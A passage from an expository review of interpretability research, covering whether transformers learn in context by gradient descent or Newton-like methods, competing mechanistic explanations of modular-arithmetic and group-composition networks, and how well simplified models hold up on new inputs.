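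The construction puts each example into a single token, $(x_i, y_i)$, and the query into another, $(x_q, 0)$. It uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, so the raw scores serve as the attention weights. The query and key matrices keep the inputs and drop the labels, which makes the score of example $i$ the product $x_i^\top x_q$. The value matrix turns each example into the error that the starting weights $W_0$ make on it, $W_0x_i - y_i$. A final matrix multiplies everything by $\eta/N$. The layer therefore adds $-\Delta W x_q$ to the query's label entry, and flipping the sign gives the change in the prediction. If $W_0$ is zero, the whole prediction is

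$$\hat y = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i^\top x_q)$$

The examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) fit $y = 2x$. The gradient at a weight of zero is −(1 × 2 + 2 × 4)/2 = −5, so one step with a learning rate of 0.2 raises the weight from 0 to 1, and the prediction for a query of 3 is 3. In the attention layer, the scores are 3 and 6 and the values are −2 and −4. Multiplying each score by its value and adding the results gives −30. Multiplying that by 0.2/2 gives −3, and flipping the sign gives 3 again. One step has moved the prediction halfway from 0 to the correct answer, 6.

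The layer computes the prediction directly from the examples without explicitly producing the weight 1, so "carrying out gradient descent" can only mean computing the prediction that a gradient step would have given. The same formula describes a sum of the labels weighted by how similar each example is to the query, which statisticians call kernel smoothing. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge this but consider the kernel smoothing view too limited, because it applies only to a single layer, while several layers can take several gradient steps.

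### Comparing a trained layer with the construction

They trained a single linear attention layer on random problems with ten examples of ten numbers each. Every problem had its own true weights and no noise. They only had to choose the learning rate for the construction, and they tuned it on 10,000 problems.

The trained layer and the gradient step had the same loss. A well-tuned gradient step still has about half the squared error of always predicting zero, so the layer can't be computing exact least squares, which would make no error because ten noise-free examples determine ten weights. The layer could still be using another method whose errors are equally large but occur on different problems.

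In the second comparison, on 10,000 new problems, the two sets of predictions were almost identical, and so were their sensitivities (the derivatives of the prediction with respect to the query). The prediction is linear in the query, so its sensitivity is the weight vector the layer has implicitly fitted to the prompt. If the two methods' vectors agree in direction and length, their predictions agree on every query for that prompt.

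To compare the weights, the researchers corrected for an arbitrary scale factor and averaged the trained weights with the constructed ones. The averaged layer had the same loss as both originals. Averaging two networks that compute the same function in different ways generally produces a network that performs badly, so this result rules out the possibility that the trained weights were unrelated to the constructed ones and merely gave the same outputs. The test adds less here than it would for a deep network, because if two single linear layers agree on all inputs, their weights can differ little beyond that scale factor.

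The next test used inputs outside the training range, which could expose a layer that had only fitted typical problems. With larger inputs, the trained layer and the gradient step got worse together. Gradient descent fails here because the step becomes too large. In the example above, if the inputs double to 2 and 4 and the labels to 4 and 8, the same learning rate moves the weight from 0 to 4, well past the correct value of 2. This shared failure is better evidence that the layer carries out gradient descent than shared success would be, because any good regression method would succeed.

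Finally, the researchers applied the layer up to 50 times in a row, although they had trained it for a single use. At the original step size, repeating either the layer or the gradient step led to divergence. With the step size cut to 0.75 of its original value, both reduced the loss at the same rate. A shortcut that worked only from the starting point would have failed this test.

The match depends on the training data. When the researchers trained repeatedly on one small fixed set of problems instead of drawing new ones, the layer did not align with gradient descent. With more than about 2,000 problems, alignment was almost perfect. Presumably a layer trained on few problems can rely on features specific to those problems.

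These tests leave little doubt about the single layer, but its agreement with gradient descent is less surprising than it looks. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that no single linear attention layer can do better than one gradient step on such problems, so any successful training run would have to arrive at that solution. *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) reports that gated recurrent networks, an older design that reads its input one item at a time, learn the same step, which also suggests that the task determines the solution.

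The match can disappear if the task changes. The true weights in these problems average zero, so zero is the natural starting point. Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent*, studied problems whose true weights have a nonzero average. The equivalence then no longer holds, and an error remains however many heads the layer has. This error depends on the initial guess in the query token, which is zero in the usual set-up.

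### More layers and a modified algorithm

The construction extends to several layers, with one gradient step per layer. Trained models with two or five linear attention layers don't match it, because they do better than two or five gradient steps. von Oswald and colleagues found that a variant they call GD++ describes these models well. It takes the usual step and also transforms the inputs in each layer:

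$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma XX^\top)\,x_j$$

Here the columns of $X$ are the examples' inputs. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 8 in one direction and 1 in another. Gradient descent uses the same learning rate in both directions, and the rate must be small enough not to overshoot in the first, so progress in the second is slow. The transformation changes a curvature $\lambda$ to $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$. With $\gamma = 0.08$, the two curvatures become 1.04 and 0.85, so one learning rate suits both.

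A model that applies one layer twice needs a single value of $\gamma$. For five separate layers, the researchers tuned ten numbers, a learning rate and a $\gamma$ for each layer, and again got almost perfect alignment. This is weaker evidence than the single-layer match, because they modified the algorithm after the plain version had failed and then fitted it. Averaging the five-layer model's trained weights with the constructed ones also increased the loss, except for some random seeds. This may only mean that their correction for equivalent weights was too simple, but without a successful averaging test, the evidence for the five-layer model is limited to the match in outputs and sensitivities.

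Standard transformers also have softmax attention and layer normalisation, and both weakened the match. A single softmax head could not do as well as a gradient step. For small scores $s$, the exponential is roughly $1 + s$, and the constant 1 adds an unwanted plain average of the examples, which a second head can subtract. Layers with two heads did much better, though still not as well as a gradient step, and their trained weights showed the expected cancellation.

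### A faster rival

Gradient descent is a first-order method, because it uses only the slope of the loss. Second-order methods also use its curvature. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that deeper transformers resemble one of these, the iterative Newton method. It improves an estimate $M$ of the inverse of $S = X^\top X$, where $X$ now has one row per example:

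$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad w_k = M_k X^\top y$$

In the example with two points, $S$ is 5 and $X^\top y$ is 10. If $M_0$ is 0.1, the Newton method starts from a weight of 1, the same weight the first gradient step reached.

| further updates | weight by gradient descent | weight by Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 1.992 |
| 4 | 1.938 | 1.99997 |

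Gradient descent halves the error at every step, while Newton's method squares the fraction of the error that remains. After $k$ updates, Newton's method reaches the same weight as gradient descent does after $2^k$ steps from zero. With many inputs, this holds exactly if $M_0$ is a multiple of the identity matrix. A single prediction can therefore match both methods, and only the rate of progress from layer to layer can distinguish them.

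Fu and colleagues measured that pace in a 12-layer GPT-2-style softmax transformer, trained on problems with 20 inputs and up to 40 examples. They trained a new linear readout for each layer to get its current prediction, then found the number of steps at which each algorithm's errors were most similar to the layer's. From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer advanced by about three Newton updates. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially, as expected if three Newton updates multiply that number by eight.

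They then made the problems harder for gradient descent by giving half of the directions 100 times the variance of the rest. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge, but the transformer still performed like 21 Newton updates. Twelve layers that each took one plain gradient step could not have done this.

The result is much stronger evidence against plain gradient descent than for Newton's method. BFGS, another second-order method, also progressed in step with the layers, so Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method. The last layers don't help distinguish these algorithms, because they all converge to the least-squares solution. Some of the apparent progress may also come from the readouts, since each layer's readout was trained separately to predict the labels from whatever that layer contained.

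Part of the disagreement is about what counts as gradient descent. von Oswald and colleagues note that the transformation in GD++ resembles a crude approximation to a matrix inverse. Fu's team cites a later finding by Vladymyrov and colleagues that a variant of gradient descent can imitate Newton's method and converge as fast. Anyone who counts such variants as gradient descent can keep the original claim, but the claim then rules out far fewer algorithms.

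### What an architecture can run and what training finds

Weights exist that let the same kind of network run either gradient descent or Newton's method. Fu and colleagues prove that a transformer with $k + 8$ layers can carry out $k$ Newton updates. Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, show that two layers of linear attention alone can perform one Newton update for inverting a matrix. The existence of weights that implement an algorithm is no reason to expect training to produce them. *Learning without training* (2025), which derives an exact gradient step in another simplified setting, accordingly calls its result an existence proof.

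A construction can fail to describe the model it was meant to support. With 12 layers, the $k + 8$ construction performs only four Newton updates, but the trained model behaves as if it had performed 21, so its weights don't implement that construction.

It is also risky to infer that a transformer does not carry out an algorithm because no known construction fits the algorithm into a transformer that small. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) finds that gradient descent needs four steps to do about as well as a closed-form solution implemented in a very small transformer. The paper suggests that this transformer is too simple to carry out four steps, because a known construction uses a slightly larger transformer for just two. But that construction shows only that the larger size is sufficient, and a more compact construction may exist.

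Impossibility proofs are more informative, though they concern only exact computation. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) prove that one layer with a single softmax head cannot exactly square its inputs, and gradient descent requires multiplication. In their experiments, deeper standard transformers at first improved faster than gradient descent, but 32 and 64 layers performed about the same. The squared error levelled off around $10^{-8}$, which is accurate enough for most purposes but almost a million times worse than gradient descent.

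Linear attention has no such limit and can represent the exact solution, yet Liu and colleagues found that ordinary training got stuck at an error of about $10^{-5}$. They had to train the model on individual gradient steps and reduce the noise in training to come close to the precision of the computer's arithmetic.

Theory can sometimes close this gap. In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) prove that training a transformer to predict the next item in a sequence produces an internal optimiser under certain conditions on the data. They also prove that this optimiser recovers the true distribution only if the data meet a stricter condition.

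### Softmax attention and classification

Language models choose among tokens, which is closer to classification than to regression. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) extends the construction to classification with softmax attention. One gradient step from zero weights on the cross-entropy loss adds up the examples' labels, weighted by $x_i^\top x_q$, much as in regression.

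For softmax attention they replace this product with a kernel, a function that measures similarity. They use $\exp(-\|x_i - x_q\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, which for vectors of length one is proportional to $\exp(x_i^\top x_q/\sigma^2)$. This is the exponential in the softmax. The softmax also divides by the sum over all examples, and they treat that division as a learning rate that adapts to the context:

$$\text{logits} = c\;\frac{\sum_i y_i\, e^{x_i^\top x_q/\sigma^2}}{\sum_i e^{x_i^\top x_q/\sigma^2}}$$

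Here $y_i$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0s elsewhere. The researchers trained one-layer models on prompts with 100 labelled points in five classes. With $c$ and $\sigma$ tuned, the formula closely matched the trained model's predictions, sensitivities and confidence on individual prompts. Without the adaptive learning rate, kernel gradient descent was almost as accurate as the transformer but had a higher loss because its predictions were less confident.

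The match is good, but "gradient descent" is a questionable name for the formula. Its learning rate depends on the query, falling when many examples lie nearby, whereas an ordinary learning rate is fixed in advance. The formula is just as well described as a vote among the examples, weighted by their similarity to the query. Some training runs also produced a different strategy, in which the model attends to the examples least like the query and rules out their labels. Dragutinović and colleagues call this elimination and restrict their main results to the more common strategy. So even in this small setting, the architecture and task didn't determine which solution training would produce.

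### Pretrained language models

All the matches so far come from transformers trained specifically to solve problems from examples. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that language models acquire this ability as a by-product of predicting ordinary text. They distinguish the claim that some weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent from the claim that pretraining produces such weights for every well-defined task. They are right that evidence for the first doesn't support the second, though few people would defend the second in so general a form.

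Their more specific arguments vary in strength, and the one based on counting zeros in the weights is inconclusive. In the construction by von Oswald's team, more than 99.99 percent of the entries in the query and key matrices would be zero at the size of LLaMA-7B, while LLaMA-7B's actual matrices have far fewer entries near zero. But rotating the residual stream would fill in the construction's zeros without changing what it computes.

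Changing the order of the examples is a better test. A gradient step on all the examples at once gives the same result in any order, but LLaMA-7B's predictions changed with the order. The model therefore isn't exactly equivalent to such a step, though it could still be taking an approximate one that is affected by where each example appears in the prompt. Versions of gradient descent that depend on order were much less sensitive to it than LLaMA-7B was.

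Shen and colleagues also finetuned LLaMA-7B on the examples and compared the results with its output when the same examples were in the prompt. The most probable tokens overlapped less between the two methods than between two orderings of the same prompt. On news topics, finetuning reached only 42 percent accuracy with eight examples and 69 percent with 512. These results are mainly evidence against the finetuning claim. The original proposal concerns a hidden linear model. The researchers tried to imitate it by finetuning the value matrix of a single layer, but they had to guess which layer to use. They acknowledge they could not search all the possibilities, and conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

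More recently, *The Alchemy of Thought* (Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2026) compared only the outputs of three language models and two simple classifiers. All were given the same examples, chosen for their similarity to each test item. One classifier was logistic regression, standing in for gradient descent, and the other took a majority vote among the examples. The language models agreed slightly more with the vote than with logistic regression, and agreed with both mainly when the examples were relevant. On film reviews with ten examples, the language models were 90 to 93 percent accurate and the classifiers 72 to 73 percent, probably because the language models could already recognise sentiment.

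Their measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for the agreement expected from how often each label occurs, but not for the agreement between two accurate methods that are usually both right. With four equally common labels, two methods that are each 88 percent accurate and make unrelated errors would have a kappa of about 0.71. High agreement on easy datasets is therefore poor evidence of a shared algorithm, and we can't learn much about attention from a slight preference for voting.

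Based on their theory, Xie and colleagues added an initial guess to prompts that asked Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to rate how similar two sentences were. The guess consistently reduced the error, as one would expect if the models started from it and improved it using the examples. But the error would also fall if the models simply treated the guess as a useful hint. To distinguish these explanations, one would need to find the current estimate inside the network and check whether later layers correct it by the amount that a gradient step would.

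## Can different mechanisms fit the same network equally well?

Gradient descent and Newton's method predict different rates of improvement from layer to layer, so an experiment can favour one over the other. Other competing explanations are harder to tell apart. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data allow only one set of values for its parameters. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to explanations of neural networks, where an explanation is identifiable if no other meets the same standard. Small networks that do arithmetic are useful for finding competing explanations because researchers can test every input.

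### Two ways to add on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. They found that its embeddings place the numbers around circles. With modulus $p$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$ and $k$ is a whole number that differs between circles. The attention and MLP layers combine the coordinates of the two inputs:

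$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

The output matrices then give each candidate answer $c$ the logit $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is highest for the correct answer. The network adds up the logits from five circles, and these largely cancel for the other answers.

A weighted sum of five such cosines explained 95 percent of the variance in the logits, and replacing the logits with this sum lowered the loss. Removing the five frequencies made the network no better than guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

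Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this algorithm the Clock. They trained similar networks modulo 59 and found a second algorithm, the Pizza, in a transformer with constant attention. This network can't use attention to multiply coordinates, so it averages the two embeddings instead. The average lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre that depends only on $a+b$, and these lines divide the disc into slices. The logit is approximately

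$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

For 5 + 4 modulo 7 with $k = 1$, neighbouring numbers are 51.4 degrees apart. The number 5 is at 257.1 degrees, with coordinates (−0.22, −0.97), and 4 is at 205.7 degrees, with coordinates (−0.90, −0.43). The Clock's two identities give 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22 and 0.88 + 0.10 = 0.97 (allowing for rounding). The point (−0.22, 0.97) is at 102.9 degrees, the position of 2, the right answer.

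The Pizza averages the coordinates to get (−0.56, −0.70). This point is on the line for 2, which passes through the centre at 51.4 degrees, half the angle of 2. The network can compute the answer from this point using absolute values, which are easy to compute with ReLU neurons (neurons that replace negative values with zero). In the simplest version, the first coordinate of the result is |−0.56| − |−0.70| = −0.14. The second is the absolute value of the averaged coordinates' sum minus the absolute value of their difference, all divided by $\sqrt2$, or (1.26 − 0.14)/1.41 = 0.79. The point (−0.14, 0.79) is at about 100 degrees, which is again closest to 2.

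The algorithms differ in how far the correct answer's logit exceeds the others. The table applies the two logit formulas to three sums that all equal 2 modulo 7.

| sum | Clock: logit of 2 | Clock: next highest | Pizza: logit of 2 | Pizza: next highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 5 + 4 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 6 + 3 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

Since 6 and 3 are almost opposite each other, their average is close to the centre, where all the lines meet.

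Zhong and colleagues quantified this contrast with a measure called distance irrelevance. It is the typical spread of the correct answers' logits among pairs with the same difference $a-b$, divided by their spread over all pairs. A value near 0 means that the difference determines the logit, as in the Pizza. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and a standard transformer 0.85. A second test compares how sensitive a logit is to each of the two embeddings. The Pizza adds the embeddings first, so the two sensitivities should be identical, whereas in the Clock each depends on the other input. The cosine similarity between the two sensitivities was 0.99 in the constant-attention network and 0.33 in the standard one.

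The fit to the logits alone is less decisive. When Zhong and colleagues kept one circle of the constant-attention network at a time, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance, but the Clock formula explained 75 percent. Someone who tested only the Clock could easily have concluded that it was the right mechanism with an imperfect fit.

Later papers question how different the two types of network are. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) finds that Clock networks also form a disc and depend on $a-b$. That dependence is compatible with Zhong's measurements if it is weak. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both types as versions of one procedure. In this procedure, each group of neurons narrows the answer to roughly evenly spaced numbers, such as every fourth number, and combining groups with different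 spacings singles out one answer. Whether the two networks share an algorithm depends on how much detail the definition of "algorithm" includes.

### Two accounts of the same networks

The Clock and the Pizza describe different networks. In a related dispute, two teams trained the same kind of network on the same task and disagreed about how it worked. The task was to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons receives two rearrangements and must output the single rearrangement equivalent to doing one after the other.

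Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the network multiplies matrices. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. On their account, the network looks up the matrices of the two inputs, multiplies them, and multiplies the result by the inverse of each candidate answer's matrix. For the correct answer, this gives the identity matrix, whose diagonal has the largest possible sum. Modular addition is the special case in which the matrices are rotations, so the proposal generalises the Clock.

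In the main network that Chughtai and colleagues studied, two representations explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the logits and almost all of the variance in the embeddings. Deleting the product of one representation's matrices from the hidden layer raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. But about 12 percent of the variance in most neurons remained unexplained, and the researchers' explanation of how ReLU neurons could do the multiplication covered only matrices with a single entry.

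In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up and found no matrix multiplication, except for a representation consisting only of 1 and −1. Each input could change a neuron's value in only a few distinct ways. Suppose a neuron checks whether the object in position 1 ends up in position 5. The first rearrangement moves that object to some position $m$, and the second moves whatever is in some position $n$ to position 5, so the object ends up in position 5 only if $m = n$. The neuron can test this by giving each position a different number from 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 and subtracting the number for $n$ from the number for $m$, because the result is zero only when the positions match. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pair of positions, are enough to identify any rearrangement. The set of rearrangements that pass a check is called a coset.

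One of their interventions supports this account over the matrix account. A ReLU discards negative sums, although a negative sum is as clear a sign as a positive one that the positions don't match. When Stander and colleagues replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, accuracy stayed perfect and the average loss fell from about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to below $10^{-12}$. The matrix account gives no reason to expect this improvement. They also showed that neurons that track cosets produce much of the pattern that Chughtai and colleagues attributed to matrices, so most of the earlier evidence fits both accounts.

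Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both teams had described individual neurons correctly, but not how the neurons work together. The coset account also didn't explain why each neuron uses a single representation, or which of many possible sets of numbers it adds. They linked the two accounts through a small set of vectors that the matrices only shuffle. For the most common representation of the 120 rearrangements, this set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one per object. A neuron that tracks one of these vectors follows the matrix representation but takes only a few values. A complete circuit has at least one neuron for each of the 25 pairs of vectors.

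This explained why networks in the earlier results learned this representation much more often than another one with matrices of the same size. The other representation's smallest set has ten vectors, so a complete circuit for it would need 100 neurons.

To compare explanations, Wu and colleagues turned each one into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a given network. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates the margin by which the correct answer's logit exceeds the others. It then bounds how far the real network's logits can be from the idealised ones. If the margin is larger than this bound, the real network must also be right. A good explanation makes the proof faster than running the network on all 14,400 pairs of inputs.

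| method | average accuracy proved, 100 networks | average time |
|---|---|---|
| running every pair | 100% | 2.20 s |
| coset account | 0% | not reported |
| unified account | 50.4% | 0.75 s |

Proofs based on the unified account guaranteed an accuracy near 100 percent for about half of the networks and guaranteed nothing for the rest. On inspection, 45 percent of the networks did not fit the account, for example because some pairs of vectors had no neuron. The average guaranteed accuracy for the remaining 55 percent was 91.7 percent.

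That settles the dispute for roughly half of the networks. Nobody has fully explained the rest, which also show the patterns that both earlier teams reported. The coset account's zero doesn't refute it, because Wu and colleagues had to make an informal explanation precise and may have been too pessimistic. They also repeated Stander's interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and got results in the same direction. A successful intervention may therefore be only weak support for an explanation, even though a failed one can be strong evidence against it.

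Theory can sometimes reduce the number of possible mechanisms before anyone examines a network. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves that, in an idealised form of training, each neuron settles on one representation and a majority vote across neurons determines the output. The proof covers only some of the groups in which the order of combination doesn't matter, so it excludes the rearrangements of five objects, where order does matter.

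### Counting all the explanations

Méloux and colleagues used networks so small that they could list the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates. One is to check that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse.

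They first removed neurons and connections in every possible combination and kept the 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they found an average of 535.8 ways to label its neurons as logic gates that agreed with the neurons' activations. They then started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that could serve as the intermediate gates. They found 159 assignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. In total, they found more than 45,000 explanations for one tiny network.

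The problem was worse in larger networks. Widening each hidden layer from two to five neurons raised the median number of labelled circuits from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect assignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on up to four logic functions at once reduced these numbers, presumably because it left fewer spare neurons.

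These counts overstate the disagreement, because they treat the same algorithm in two places as two explanations. XOR also has only four distinct inputs apart from noise, so an explanation has few chances to fail. Even so, two different algorithms passed the causal test perfectly in the same network. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, even though those layers had only three neurons each.

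### When the map does the work

Méloux and colleagues matched algorithms to groups of neurons. Other researchers first transform the activations, as Geiger and colleagues did with a learned rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the transformation can be any reversible function. They prove that any algorithm for a task then matches any network perfectly under interchange interventions, given five assumptions:

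- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Every layer keeps the inputs distinct, so no two inputs produce the same activations.
- In every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The first four are plausible for language models, at least approximately. They allow the map to act as a lookup table. Because the activations identify the input, the map can compute the value the algorithm's variable would have. After a swap, it can choose activations that make the rest of the network produce whatever output the algorithm predicts. The map then does the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

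The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not solve the task. When the task was to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, a flexible map (itself a neural network) reached over 80 percent accuracy on a small network with random weights. Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia models on sentences like the one about John and Mary, using an algorithm with one variable that records whether the repeated name is the first or second of the pair. With a flexible map, this algorithm perfectly matched randomly initialised models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters.

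Not every algorithm fitted in practice. One that copies the first object and compares everything at the end stayed near 50 percent, probably because even the flexible map was too small. The maps for the name sentences also failed on names absent from their training data, which suggests that they had partly memorised the names.

Restricting the map to rotations makes the test somewhat informative again. A rotation can only form weighted sums of activations, so it can't compute much of the algorithm itself. In the largest Pythia model, accuracy with a rotation rose during training at roughly the same pace as the model's own ability, while accuracy with the most flexible map was almost perfect throughout. A rotation can still contribute to the score, since accuracy with one was sometimes higher than the model's own.

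The restriction is also an assumption about how networks store information. In the task with pairs of objects, accuracy in the third layer fell sharply with a rotation but stayed almost perfect with a flexible map. The third layer may no longer have contained the variable, or it may have stored the variable in a form that no rotation can isolate. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be. They recommend rotations only when there is reason to believe the network stores the relevant information linearly.

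### Choosing between the survivors

Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation could not narrow the candidates to one, and they doubt that a completely different explanation should be rejected just because it has one more neuron. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which a symmetry of the network swaps the two smallest explanations, so any rule that respects the symmetry must rate them equally.

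Stricter causal tests should help more. Interchange intervention accuracy checks only the neurons that an explanation mentions. Méloux and colleagues point out that full causal abstraction must also account for the other neurons, so leaving a neuron out of an explanation would require a causal reason. This requirement would probably eliminate many of the 85 XOR circuits. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes a way to define a single standard explanation. The method treats two histories of a system as the same state if they lead to the same predictions about its future, and uses the smallest set of states that preserves those predictions. According to the paper, existing causal criteria are hard to apply to complex systems with randomness.

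A pragmatist may not mind having several explanations. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Two approximate explanations can also coexist if they agree on whatever someone wants to predict or control. The Clock and the Pizza give the same answer to every sum but predict different results when the network is damaged. With only one circle left, the constant-attention network answered 32.8 percent of sums correctly and failed completely at certain differences between the inputs, as the Pizza predicts. The standard transformer's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

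## Does the match hold on new and adversarial inputs?

Researchers could compare the Clock and the Pizza on every pair of numbers. A language model has too many possible inputs for that, so researchers score its simplified models on a sample. For example, the effect explained for head 10.7 is an average over ordinary web text. Inputs outside the sample don't count toward the average, so a simplified model can do anything on them without lowering its score.

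Suppose a component's output has two entries. On familiar text, the first has a variance of 99 and the second a variance of 1. A simplified model that reproduces the first entry and treats the second as constant explains 99 percent of the variance. If both entries have a variance of 99 on another kind of text, the same model explains only 50 percent there, and no test on the familiar text would have revealed this drop.

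### Brackets and computer code

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) looked for such failures in small transformers. Their first task used sequences of nested brackets, such as "([])[]", with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The model had to predict the right closing bracket at least ten positions after the opening one. The models had two layers with one attention head each. The first layer learned to track the nesting depth, and the head in the second layer attended to the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

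The researchers simplified this second head in three ways. One version kept only the few directions in which the keys and queries (the vectors whose products give the attention scores) vary most. Another replaced each key and query with the nearest of a small set of cluster centres. Both methods computed these from 1,000 training sequences. The third used no data and gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position.

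The first version, reduced to four dimensions, made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training set filled in with different bracket types. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version's predictions differed considerably from the original's. On nesting deeper than in training, the original was about 75 percent accurate. A version with eight dimensions did badly at depths 11 and 12 in cases where the original succeeded.

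The simplified vectors apparently kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, but lost finer differences. The original model's mistakes are consistent with this, since it tended to attend to brackets two levels too high or too low. The simplified version made similar mistakes at shallow depths, so even comparing the two models' errors there would have suggested that they matched.

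The third simplification failed in the opposite direction. It matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate because the original spreads some of its attention over the wrong brackets. Using it to predict the original's behaviour would therefore overestimate the original's accuracy on deeper nesting.

In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer models to predict the next character in Java functions with at most three levels of nesting. They reduced the dimensions of one head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same in cases the original model got right. Agreement was consistently lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. It was no lower on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because real code offers other clues to the right bracket.

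Agreement dropped most for names that had already appeared in the function. Simplifying one head, which behaves like an induction head, reduced agreement on these names to 75 percent on Java and as low as 61 percent on an unfamiliar language. Agreement on the familiar Java data was already poor enough to give some warning. The gap was smaller for spaces and Java keywords, which depend more on nearby text.

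Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the simplification to more varied data might help. But a method that keeps the directions with the most variance can still discard an important feature that varies little. They tested small models, one head at a time, and expect that simplifying a whole circuit might produce larger gaps.

### Bounds that cover every nearby input

More test data can reveal failures but can't rule them out. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove limits on the error of sparse autoencoders and transcoders over whole regions of activations. Let $f$ be the component and $g$ the replacement network. For an autoencoder, which only has to return its input, $f(h) = h$. The replacement is δ-equivalent to the component on a set $\mathcal{H}$ if

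$$\|f(h) - g(h)\|_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal{H}$$

The double bars stand for the largest absolute entry, so no output entry may be off by more than $\delta$ on any input in the set. This is a worst-case bound like the one Beckers and colleagues define, but limited to a neighbourhood.

To build the set, Ladner and Althoff took sentences from Wikipedia, picked an ambiguous word in each, and reworded the text before it. They recorded the activations at that word for every rewording and took the smallest box containing them, which spans the lowest to the highest recorded value of each entry.

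Computing the smallest valid $\delta$ exactly is usually infeasible, but one can bound it above and below. An attack uses gradient ascent to search the box for an input on which $f$ and $g$ differ as much as possible, and any difference it finds is a lower bound. A verifier computes a region guaranteed to contain every possible difference, which gives an upper bound.

For example, let the component be a single ReLU neuron and the replacement $0.5h + 0.25$, with $h$ between −1 and 1. An attack that stops at $h = 0.8$ finds a difference of 0.8 − 0.65 = 0.15. A crude verifier uses only the two output ranges, 0 to 1 for the neuron and −0.25 to 0.75 for the replacement, which limit the difference to at most 1.25. The true maximum is therefore between 0.15 and 1.25. A better verifier, such as the one Ladner and Althoff use, also uses the fact that both receive the same $h$. On this interval, the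 neuron's output is $0.5h$ plus something between 0 and 0.5. Subtracting the replacement cancels $0.5h$ and leaves a difference between −0.25 and 0.25. In this example, 0.25 is the exact maximum, but in a large network the bound remains somewhat above the true maximum.

In GPT-2, the certified error grew from layer to layer. The errors found by the attack also grew, so a loose verifier can't fully explain the increase.

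### Which features survive a paraphrase?

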